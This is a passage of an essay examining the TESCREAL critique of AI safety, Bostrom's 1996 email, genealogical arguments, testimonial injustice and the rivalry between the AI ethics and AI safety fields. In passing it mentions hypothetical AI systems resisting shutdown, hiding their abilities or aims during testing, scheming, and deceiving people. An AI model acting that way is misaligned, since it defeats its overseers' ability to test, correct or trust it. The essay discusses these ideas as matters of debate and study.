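Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a fierce critic of the movement, found the message in 2022. According to Torres's account in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, someone from the original discussion confirmed that the email was genuine. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom's, who apparently warned Bostrom.

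Bostrom then published the email himself on 9 January 2023, in *Apology for an Old Email*, saying he feared that others would use it in a smear campaign. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised within a day of sending it. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care a moral travesty that sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and he left the question to people who knew more. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense but supported wide choice for parents, including some genetic enhancement.

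Press reports followed, including Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* at Oxford, where Bostrom worked. The university investigated and, according to a letter Bostrom quotes on his website, concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Torres had concluded the opposite, partly because Bostrom never said which part of his claim about intelligence was false.

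The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, posted a one-paragraph statement saying that effective altruism rests on the belief that "all people count equally" and condemning Bostrom's words as reckless and reprehensible. Many members disliked it. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, denied that this was a core belief and thought the Centre was pretending to speak for people it didn't represent. Others answered that giving equal weight to everyone's interests, wherever they live, is what sets the movement apart. The Centre later explained that it had drafted the paragraph as a quote for journalists and that posting it on the forum in that form had been a mistake. It also said it hadn't meant to imply that Bostrom thought some people counted for less.

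Readers could easily have drawn that implication, because the Centre had answered a claim about test scores with a principle about moral worth. A person can believe that groups differ in average test scores and still value everyone equally. But governments that thought some groups less intelligent have often treated them as worth less. Effective altruists later argued about how much this history mattered.

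### What the forum argued about

The EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists a response by Habiba Banu with a score of 231 and a rival post by the user Cinera with 156. A third post, on whether effective altruists understand how to apologise, has 151. The scores show strong support for several opposing readings, though they aren't a headcount, because experienced members' votes count for more.

Banu found the apology defensive and argued that someone who discusses race and intelligence without asking where the ideas came from will probably miss something important and get the answer wrong. Eugenicists also believed that science was on their side. American eugenics programmes sterilised about 60,000 people, and Nazi defendants at Nuremberg submitted an American eugenicist's book as evidence. This history is a reason to be less confident when a similar claim seems obvious.

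Other members examined the email sentence by sentence. An anonymous commenter agreed that it was needlessly offensive, but asked whether the belief about IQ was outside mainstream opinion at the time. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association had reported that Black Americans' average IQ score was about 15 points below white Americans'. The commenter concluded that Bostrom deserved criticism for his callousness but not for that belief. Another commenter, a Nigerian living in Britain, thought slightly better of Bostrom after the apology because he hadn't pretended to hold a more acceptable view. Several people doubted his sincerity and asked whether he regretted the email or only the publicity.

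Examining the sentences separately cleared up some confusion, such as the suggestion that Bostrom had denied Black people's equal worth. But context would have improved the argument about facts too. The same task force said that nobody knew what caused the gap and that there was no direct support for a genetic explanation. In his email, Bostrom went quickly from test scores to stupidity. Someone who knew how eugenicists had used intelligence tests would probably have examined that step.

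None of this shows whether an AI system could escape human control. At most, the email and the later apology are evidence about Bostrom's judgment at 23 and at 49. Torres claimed more broadly that the email was typical of the movement Bostrom helped to found.

### The TESCREAL bundle

In April 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru set out the full argument in a paper in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Torres and Gebru argue that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

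TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world abruptly. Modern cosmists hope our successors will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

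Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, collects much of its evidence:

| Link in the argument | Evidence that Gebru and Torres offer |
|---|---|
| From eugenics to transhumanism | The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
| From transhumanism to the later movements | An Extropian coined "singularitarian" in 1991; Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in Extropian circles before Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and Bostrom wrote early longtermist papers |
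| Shared attitudes | Promises of utopia, great interest in IQ, the 1996 emails, and support for Charles Murray's work |
| From the movements to AI companies | Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute over $1.6 million and backed DeepMind after its founders met him through the institute's 2010 summit; Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million; Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic |

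According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres think these movements' ideas drive the race to build AGI, even though many of the people in it don't share them. They also distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to redesign people within a generation.

### How strong are the links?

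The financial links are the best documented. Wealthy people who took superintelligence seriously helped fund several of the leading laboratories. But companies also have a simpler, commercial motive for building a machine that can do most paid work, and we can't tell from the history how quickly they would have tried without the ideology.

Huxley's double role is also well documented. How much it proves depends on what "eugenics" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) contrasts the word's literal meaning, "good birth", with its association with forced sterilisation and mass murder. Letting parents test embryos for disease is eugenics in the literal sense, but it lacks the compulsion that made California's programme so cruel. Gebru and Torres reply that the old prejudices have survived the change of method.

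Their evidence for this is mixed. In 2002 Bostrom published a founding paper on existential risk that included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less intelligent people had more children. Torres reasonably regards this as a eugenicist's worry. But Bostrom also said in the paper that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that human evolution is too slow for dysgenic pressures to matter. Torres also quotes a transhumanist document, mostly by Bostrom, that condemns the racism and coercion of the old eugenics. Torres thinks the movement's behaviour contradicts this condemnation, but acknowledges that some longtermists don't hold the discriminatory views.

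The links to effective altruism are looser, since it began with global poverty. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the acronym is useful for showing outsiders what Silicon Valley takes for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres often treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

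### The genetic fallacy

Even if every link is sound, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude from this alone that advanced AI is safe. The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim only because of where it came from.

Statistics has a much closer connection to eugenics than AI safety does. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. Researchers use these men's methods to measure racial bias in algorithms. The methods' origin doesn't make the results less accurate, because mathematicians can check the methods without relying on their inventors' views on race.

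Where a belief came from can still be a reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. If you believed this and then discovered that somebody had slipped you the pill, you should stop being confident, but you wouldn't have learned that Napoleon lost. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and it works only if whatever caused the belief had nothing to do with whether it was true.

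Probability shows how far debunking can go. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a claim is true, and then learn that a certain community believes it. If the community would believe it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, your estimate should rise:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

Now suppose you discover that the community's history would have led it to believe the claim 90% of the time either way. The answer becomes:

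(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

The AI safety community's belief that AI is dangerous would count against that claim only if its members were more likely to believe it when it is false than when it is true. Even a completely successful explanation of why they believe it would therefore only cancel the weight of their opinion, leaving you where you were before you heard it. You would still have to answer any arguments they had given.

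Most beliefs also have some accident in their history. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation generally accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students generally rejected it. He accepted it, and was disturbed to think that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

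Amia Srinivasan discusses this kind of anxiety in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019). One possible answer is that some people are lucky in their histories. Someone raised among opponents of slavery might have accepted it in another century, but that gives them little reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. Srinivasan is also interested in using genealogy to study what an idea does in the world. A history of the phrase "existential risk" might show which problems it makes people notice and who gains influence from it, even if every sentence containing the phrase is true.

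### When the origin is evidence

The origin of an idea matters most when people have to take someone's word for it. Readers can examine each step of the argument that a system with the wrong goals would resist being switched off, so its origin gives them less reason to doubt it. An expert's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 10% is much harder to check, because it depends on judgments the expert can't fully explain. The source's history is then evidence about how far to trust the estimate, just as a drug company's funding of a study is evidence about how far to trust the results. If people who already feared AI were the most likely to join the field, its average estimate is probably higher than that of informed people in general.

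A group's history can also affect which possibilities it overlooks. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has shown that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to accept. A community whose members have similar interests and backgrounds may be especially prone to this. Torres quotes Zoe Cremer, an internal critic of effective altruism, as saying that intelligence plays "a dominant role" in the movement. Cremer also described an internal scoring scheme that deducted points from candidates with an average IQ. People who admire intelligence this much may assume too readily that the most intelligent system will get its way, and think too little about its need for money, factories and human cooperation.

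This is the most useful suspicion the genealogy raises about AI risk, because people can investigate it directly. They can ask what a very capable system could do without a body or legal rights, and how much it could achieve by persuading or deceiving people. The danger doesn't depend on IQ being a good measure of human worth, or even of human intelligence.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) looks for omissions in AI safety research by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study identifies 2,182 papers as mainly about AI safety. Only eight of these mention race, and none names Black communities. About 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva attributes this neglect partly to the intellectual history that Gebru and Torres describe.

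The definitions explain some of this result. Each paper could have only one main subject, and the instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper about racist AI would usually count as ethics, whatever its authors thought about safety. Race is also rare elsewhere. Only 254 papers in the whole collection, or less than 0.4%, focus on it. An ordinary division of labour could produce the same figures even if eugenics had no influence.

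The division can still leave problems that nobody in AI safety looks for. For example, a filter meant to block dangerous requests might also block harmless ones written in a Black dialect, and researchers who never compare dialects wouldn't notice. Silva finds that only three of the 254 papers on race describe the harm in terms of safety. The obvious remedy is to test for more kinds of harm, which doesn't require anyone to stop studying loss of control.

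History can also help people pursue a dangerous idea without repeating old crimes. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on LessWrong, starts from the fact that eugenics went about as badly as possible for society, then asks how to avoid such outcomes if people intervene in human reproduction again. Its author treats the past as evidence about what can go wrong, which is close to what Banu had asked for.

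### What is the project for?

An idea's origin can show what its supporters hope to achieve. Many early advocates of AI safety wanted a superintelligence, as long as it was benevolent. Someone who doesn't share that hope has reason to ask why "safe AGI" should be the goal at all.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports Torres's view that people now calling for a slowdown can't be relied on. Torres expects them to join the race to build superintelligence once they think they can control it. Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, finds some support for this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept racing. Until about 2022, people in AI safety rarely proposed slowing AI down, for fear of seeming to oppose technology.

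But shared intellectual ancestry is a poor predictor of what people will do. Yudkowsky has many of the same intellectual ancestors as the executives whose laboratories he wants to stop. An organisation's current lobbying is better evidence of whether it would support a lasting ban than the mailing lists its founders read in 1996.

Gebru and Torres also make an objection that doesn't depend on the history of these ideas. They argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers can't test an undefined system like AGI as properly as they can test one built for a specific purpose. For instance, Meta advertised its program Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do much else. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

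Many people in AI safety would accept much of this. Developers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they can't test every use. Häggström adds that a capable system might hide its abilities or aims during the test. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build well-defined systems instead of general ones. This is a reasonable policy to debate, and its merits don't depend on Julian Huxley's membership in the Eugenics Society.

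### The argument without its ancestors

Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology", which he describes as digging up page after page of connections to discredited ideas. He isn't neutral, since Torres's article in Truthdig had criticised him by name for praising Charles Murray. The charge is also partly unfair, because a paper about what motivates the race to AGI has to discuss people's ideas and associations. But the charge is a good reply to readers who treat the paper as a refutation of AI risk.

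Häggström's case for the risk rests on the familiar premises that people could fairly soon build a machine far more capable than themselves and that it might have the wrong goals. Both are open to dispute, but neither is about posthumans, IQ or the distant future.

He no longer likes to use longtermist arguments in public, and thinks it simpler to point out that AI might kill everyone now alive. That could be enough. The United States has about 340 million people, so lowering the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million or more, so the reduction would be worth at least $3.4 trillion, even without counting people not yet born. Häggström cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who make a similar argument in detail. The calculation shows that longtermism is unnecessary,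 but not that the risk is large enough to reduce by that much or that anybody knows how to do it.

The fear is older than the Extropians. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we want. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came to the issue after decades of building them. The politicians who now warn of catastrophe include Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, neither of whom is a longtermist.

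How much this support is worth depends on how independent it is. Turing and Wiener couldn't have gotten their worry from LessWrong, but they knew nothing about present systems. A politician today may be repeating what AI safety groups said in a briefing. Hinton's opinion has more weight because he knows the technology and has his own reasons.

Gebru and Torres use one of Hinton's remarks against him. He told Rolling Stone that superintelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Häggström points out that they left out the other 14 words of the sentence, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Silva's paper quotes the same shortened version two years later. They should all have quoted the full sentence, since they ask others to consider context.

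The same standards apply to the origins of the critics' ideas. Torres deeply regrets having been a longtermist, and one defender of effective altruism has traced the charge that it is a secular religion to twentieth-century theology, but neither fact makes the charge false.

Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. The TESCREAL critique targets a conception in which AGI is humanity's desirable next step. Torres rejects that future, but also thinks advanced technology is likely to cause a global catastrophe and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research. These positions are consistent, because someone who doesn't want the utopia that AGI is supposed to bring has less reason to accept any risk in building it.

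## Whose concerns get treated as serious?

Torres and Yudkowsky both want companies to stop racing to build AGI. But in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres urged policymakers to understand that the people warning most loudly of doom are largely responsible for the race. People can apparently agree on a policy without respecting each other's reasons for it. Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety say that others have refused to take them seriously, and both groups can point to examples.

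### Pet issues and ghost stories

Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from each side. People in AI ethics say that opponents have called discrimination a "pet issue" of one political side, or treated their arguments as a bid for status. Some in AI safety worry that working only on such harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Critics who dismiss existential risk from AI use more colourful insults. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as Häggström recounts. In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it "just science fiction". Other critics have described the fear as a fetish or a substitute for religion, and some suspect AI companies of spreading it to distract people from the harm the companies are already doing.

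Calling something science fiction gives no reason to think it false. Häggström points out that people in 1920 would have called a moon landing in 1969 science fiction. But fiction is also full of machines nobody has built, so resembling it is very weak evidence either way. The suspicion about companies is a better argument. It is a reason to be wary of a chief executive's warning, but a much weaker reason to doubt somebody who has just left a company to give a warning.

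### What Geoffrey Hinton said

In early May 2023, Hinton left Google after ten years so that he could speak openly about the dangers of AI. He told Jake Tapper of CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle", according to Korn. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's ethics team, told Fortune (2023) she was upset that he hadn't spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020.

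Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that when Tapper asked Hinton about this, he said Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of "these things getting more intelligent than us and taking over". The magazine objected that racism and sexism are existential for the people they hurt.

It also asked Hinton whether he stood by his view. He answered that if digital intelligence became "much smarter than humans" and replaced us "as the apex intelligence", this would threaten humanity more seriously than bias and discrimination do, though he added that those two problems already exist and "need to be confronted urgently".

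Hinton was ranking two dangers, not dismissing the smaller one. But on CNN he was answering a question about a colleague, Gebru. As Grice's theory would predict, listeners assumed that his answer was relevant to the question, so the ranking sounded like his reason for not supporting her. He gave Rolling Stone a different reason, which was that he hadn't dealt with her at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case.

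Gebru and Torres quoted the Rolling Stone remark without its final clause, an omission Häggström calls a "malicious cut". The published interview includes that clause. The shortened sentence still conveys Hinton's ranking correctly, but readers who see only the ranking may well conclude that he doesn't care about bias.

But the missing words don't prove malice. Writers often trim a quotation to the part they want to dispute. Rolling Stone printed the whole sentence and still concluded that Hinton was more worried about "his hypothetical than the present reality". Gebru and Torres could also have made their point with the CNN remark, which, as the magazine quotes it, doesn't mention that bias is urgent.

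### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley* in which Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion by contrasting female intuition with facts. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker too little credence because of prejudice about who they are. The term doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as disbelieving a true statement because you have good evidence that the speaker is a liar.

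A calculation shows where the prejudice comes in. Suppose that 10% of a company's products have a serious flaw. A researcher raises the alarm about 80% of the flawed products and 10% of the sound ones. When she raises it, the probability that the product is flawed is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

Now suppose her manager thinks that she would complain about 60% of sound products. The manager will arrive at a much lower figure:

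(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%

This would be good reasoning if the manager got the 60% from the researcher's record, but testimonial injustice if it came from a stereotype about Black women. An outsider who sees only that the manager ignored the warning can't tell which it was.

Gebru's departure from Google is the best-known case in which a company rejected a warning about AI bias. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems that now run chatbots. They warned that such models pick up prejudice from their training text. Researchers had earlier given GPT-2, one such model, the words "the Black man worked as", and it had continued with "a pimp for 15 years". For "the white man", it had suggested a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president.

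Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and said she would consider resigning if the company didn't meet her conditions. She also emailed women on Google's main AI team, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned she no longer had a job. Google says she resigned. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition by mid-December calling her dismissal censorship and retaliation. The article also noted that she was one of very few Black women at Google Research.

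This may have been an injustice, though not quite the one Fricker describes. Jeff Dean, who ran AI at Google, said the paper left out too much relevant research, but also that it "surveyed valid concerns". If he meant this, he believed at least part of her warning. Language models were central to Google's business, and a company has more reason to suppress a warning if it thinks the public will find it convincing. Prejudice may still have affected how managers treated her. Google promised to investigate but never released the results, and in 2021 Dean apologised for how the company had handled her exit.

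Hinton relied on colleagues he trusted, which is a sensible way to judge a dispute you haven't witnessed. But people mostly come to trust those they have worked with, so they may take someone they haven't worked with less seriously, even if nobody is prejudiced against that person. Fricker's definition doesn't cover this, although the effect on the speaker can be much the same.

People without Gebru's reputation have an even harder time being taken seriously. Rolling Stone India describes an older Black woman in Los Angeles, called Mellow by researchers, who needed housing. Caseworkers entered her details into a system that matches homeless people with housing, and told her that her "vulnerability index" score made her ineligible. She appealed several times without success. Finally she cornered a city official at a public event, who approved a review to get her placed. The caseworkers may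 have been prejudiced, or they may have believed her but had no power to override the score.

### What people on the receiving end can know

Standpoint theory gives a reason to listen to people like Mellow that doesn't depend on anybody being prejudiced. Feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that people's place in society affects what they can easily notice, and that those with the least power sometimes see most clearly how a social arrangement works. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white homes and saw how the families behaved in private, but were never part of those families.

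Most defenders of the theory think oppression gives people experiences they can learn from, usually by comparing them with other people's and working out the cause. They don't think it automatically makes people right. The advantage also covers only some subjects. Mellow knew more about her own need for housing than the index measured, but she didn't necessarily know how it calculated her score.

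Joy Buolamwini's work fits this account well. As a student at Georgia Tech, she noticed that face-detection software often failed to find her face, so she had a fair-skinned roommate stand in when she tested her projects. Years later she had the same trouble with another project, until she put on a white Halloween mask and the software detected it at once. A developer with pale skin could have used such software for years without noticing the problem.

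Buolamwini knew from experience where to look, but she persuaded other people by measuring error rates that anyone could check. Even then, she says, people often asked why she was focused on Black women, although she had tested men and women with a range of skin tones. The question suggests that they mistook a general test of the software for a special interest, though they may still have believed her results.

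Safiya Noble, an information scholar who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, found her subject while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces. She typed "Black girls" into Google and got racist pornography. Gebru and her colleagues described a similar oversight in the filters companies use to clean training data. The filters removed slurs, but also words that gay and transgender people have reclaimed and use among themselves. Someone from those communities would be more likely to notice the mistake.

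Experience can also lead to suspicions that are harder to confirm. Noble had worked in advertising, and came to believe that Google was scanning library books partly to collect material for other projects, perhaps including its later chatbot. Google told Rolling Stone that it trained its models on data from the open web. Google's report on one model lists books among the training data, but that doesn't show the books came from the scans. A standpoint can suggest good hypotheses, but people still have to test them like any others.

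Gebru has made this approach into a research programme. Fortune (2022) reports that her institute, DAIR, studies AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to suffer its harms. The approach is less helpful for studying an AI takeover, since nobody has lived through one. The people with the most relevant experience may be engineers who watch unreleased models do things that no customer has seen.

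Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, argues that people who think AI's biggest danger is something like starting a nuclear war are often wealthy, white or male enough to escape inequality. Their social position may well explain what they pay attention to, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Comfortable people miss some dangers because they don't face them, but they may have time to think about others that people with more urgent problems overlook.

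### Were AI-risk researchers believed before 2023?

Until recently, most academics regarded researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel when a stranger tries to convert them. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent" field that had no independent conference and faced debates over whether the dangers it studied would ever appear. By then, the field did have regular workshops at the largest AI conferences.

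Fricker's category of incidental testimonial injustice might describe what happens when colleagues dismiss a researcher's worries about AI risk. Her example is a journal whose reviewers are prejudiced against a certain research method and so don't give its users a fair hearing. She calls the injustice incidental because the prejudice doesn't follow people into the rest of their lives. A white researcher whose colleagues laugh at AI risk can still expect a landlord or a police officer to believe him. A Black woman who studies algorithmic bias may face prejudice against her research and also in the rest of her life.

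Some of the doubt was reasonable, though. Transformer mentions unsupported claims that have circulated on LessWrong, such as the idea that AI systems might base their decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Krueger wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established researchers to think its members don't know enough to see how little they know. Rapid progress has since made the early dismissals look worse, but people who were wrong about AI in 2015 weren't necessarily being unfair.

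AI-risk researchers also had credibility with people who could fund their work. In the early 2010s, DeepMind offered some of them prestige, time for research, and more resources than a university could. By contrast, when thousands of people in Gebru's field signed a petition supporting her in 2020, she still couldn't persuade the managers who decided whether Google's name could appear on her paper.

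### A field with its own forums and funders

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines what people in AI safety built for themselves. Ahmed told Hendrix that they began the research because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was giving large sums to effective altruist causes in 2022. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had known the community as a tight-knit group outside the mainstream, and wanted to see how the money would affect its influence.

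The study covers four places where the community attracts people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another, according to a summary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which spreads its ideas well beyond the community.

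Ahmed found that the community could draw in outsiders who didn't share its beliefs. Bankman-Fried's fund paid some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching and do research, and they thought of it as just another grant. Other people told Ahmed they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but enjoyed the company. Ahmed also says some forum posts advised people to play down a project's links to the movement, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge how independent the project's supporters are.

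*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography and uses it to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Transformer's account supports both points. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people have to earn existing members' trust, and a job in the field isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary AI conferences, one typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

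This closeness has made the research faster, but also easier to get wrong. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods. A group of researchers has compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI.

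Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community works, but they don't measure how often it gets things wrong. Because they concentrate on AI safety, their study can't show that this community is more closed than AI ethics or any other small field whose members know each other.

The study's publication history suggests that critics of AI have faced similar pressures. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*, alongside Gebru and Torres's paper. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often told them, in effect, "don't name power". *Abstracted Away* (2026) is a similar account by three researchers who felt alienated among computer scientists. They looked for people who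 would treat their concerns as respectable, and found them in a community of critical scholars at Stanford, where they discussed the TESCREAL paper.

Sympathetic reviewers may know the subject best, but they are less likely to question the assumptions they share with the author. People in both AI safety and AI ethics have good reasons to look for friendlier readers after a hostile reception, but they then lose some of the readers most likely to find their mistakes.

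### Who asks the other side to be quiet?

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked that AI ethics and AI safety "despise each other", like the rival revolutionaries in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström quotes this and says he concluded that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected to find each side accusing the other of stealing attention. He writes that people in AI safety almost never complain to him about AI ethicists' work, only about their insistence that talk of catastrophe should stop.

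The complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected partly support Häggström. One is that people in AI ethics answer arguments about catastrophe with pejoratives. The main complaint about people in AI safety is that they play down others' concerns and disregard their expertise. But Häggström didn't count examples, and he works mostly on AI safety. His labels are also debatable. He treats Melanie Mitchell as a representative of AI ethics, although she is better known for research on how people and machines form abstractions and analogies.

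A request to talk less about extinction isn't always contemptuous. Many critics of the 2023 pause letter thought that public attention was limited and that talk of extinction was drawing it away from people already suffering. If they were right, it was reasonable to ask for some of that attention back.

Häggström thinks AI ethicists rarely explain why they reject the arguments for existential risk, and that their explanations are weak when they do. He therefore looks for psychological causes of this rejection, and admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. The first he suggests is habit: speakers on AI ethics often begin by joking that they won't be discussing the Terminator, perhaps to seem sensible, and after enough repetition they may come to believe that the whole subject is silly.

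His second explanation is political. He thinks many AI ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone alike. Finally, he thinks his own side's longtermist arguments may have made the danger seem less urgent. This last suggestion is the most useful, because people in AI safety can act on it without explaining why others think as they do.

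The first two explanations, like Chowdhury's remark about wealthy white men, can't show that anyone is mistaken. Häggström argues separately that his opponents are mistaken, but he may underestimate how much they have said. Bristow and colleagues list several arguments from AI ethics that may be wrong but have nothing to do with anyone's psychology, including that AI safety researchers don't describe how AI would cause extinction and that they assign probabilities without evidence.

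### Dismissing people by ignoring them

Even if Häggström is right about who asks for silence, a wealthy group may never need to ask. It can hire people who share its concerns, fund their work and leave everyone else off the programme. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and wondered which other views might have been heard there.

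Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) praised a conference series that brings AI safety and AI ethics together, but some felt it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". One said the AI safety field hadn't yet accepted studies of people as a necessary part of testing AI.

Silva found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of safety papers study people, 0.8% draw on systems already in use, and 0.4% audit one. Much of the evidence about bias comes from this kind of research, so a researcher who takes only benchmark scores seriously could overlook most of it without deciding that discrimination is unimportant.

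But leaving a concern out of a research paper is weak evidence of contempt for it. Three technical topics account for 72% of the safety papers in Silva's study, and the catastrophes that safety researchers publicly worry about hardly appear in those papers either. The AI ethics conferences Silva examined published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, which could reflect reviewers' tastes or where authors chose to submit their work. Several of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* thought the two communities wanted the same things, and one had trouble finding the right people to talk to.

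Large funders and conference organisers have more to answer for than a researcher who writes a paper on how neural networks work and doesn't mention race. The researcher is like a heart surgeon who never writes about broken legs, which doesn't mean the surgeon is dismissing them. Funders and organisers are closer to a surgeon who runs the hospital and never hires anyone to set bones.

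## Does attention to AI catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Many people in AI ethics think AI safety does damage even when nobody in it means to dismiss them. The distraction claim is that attention to AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms. It became a public quarrel in March 2023, within days of the open letter calling for a pause.

### The letter and the reply

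The Future of Life Institute wanted the six-month pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key companies. If they didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted watermarks to help people recognise synthetic images, and official tracking of the most capable systems.

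One of the works it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Google had told its employees to take their names off. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices because, they wrote, the harms of "so-called AI" follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

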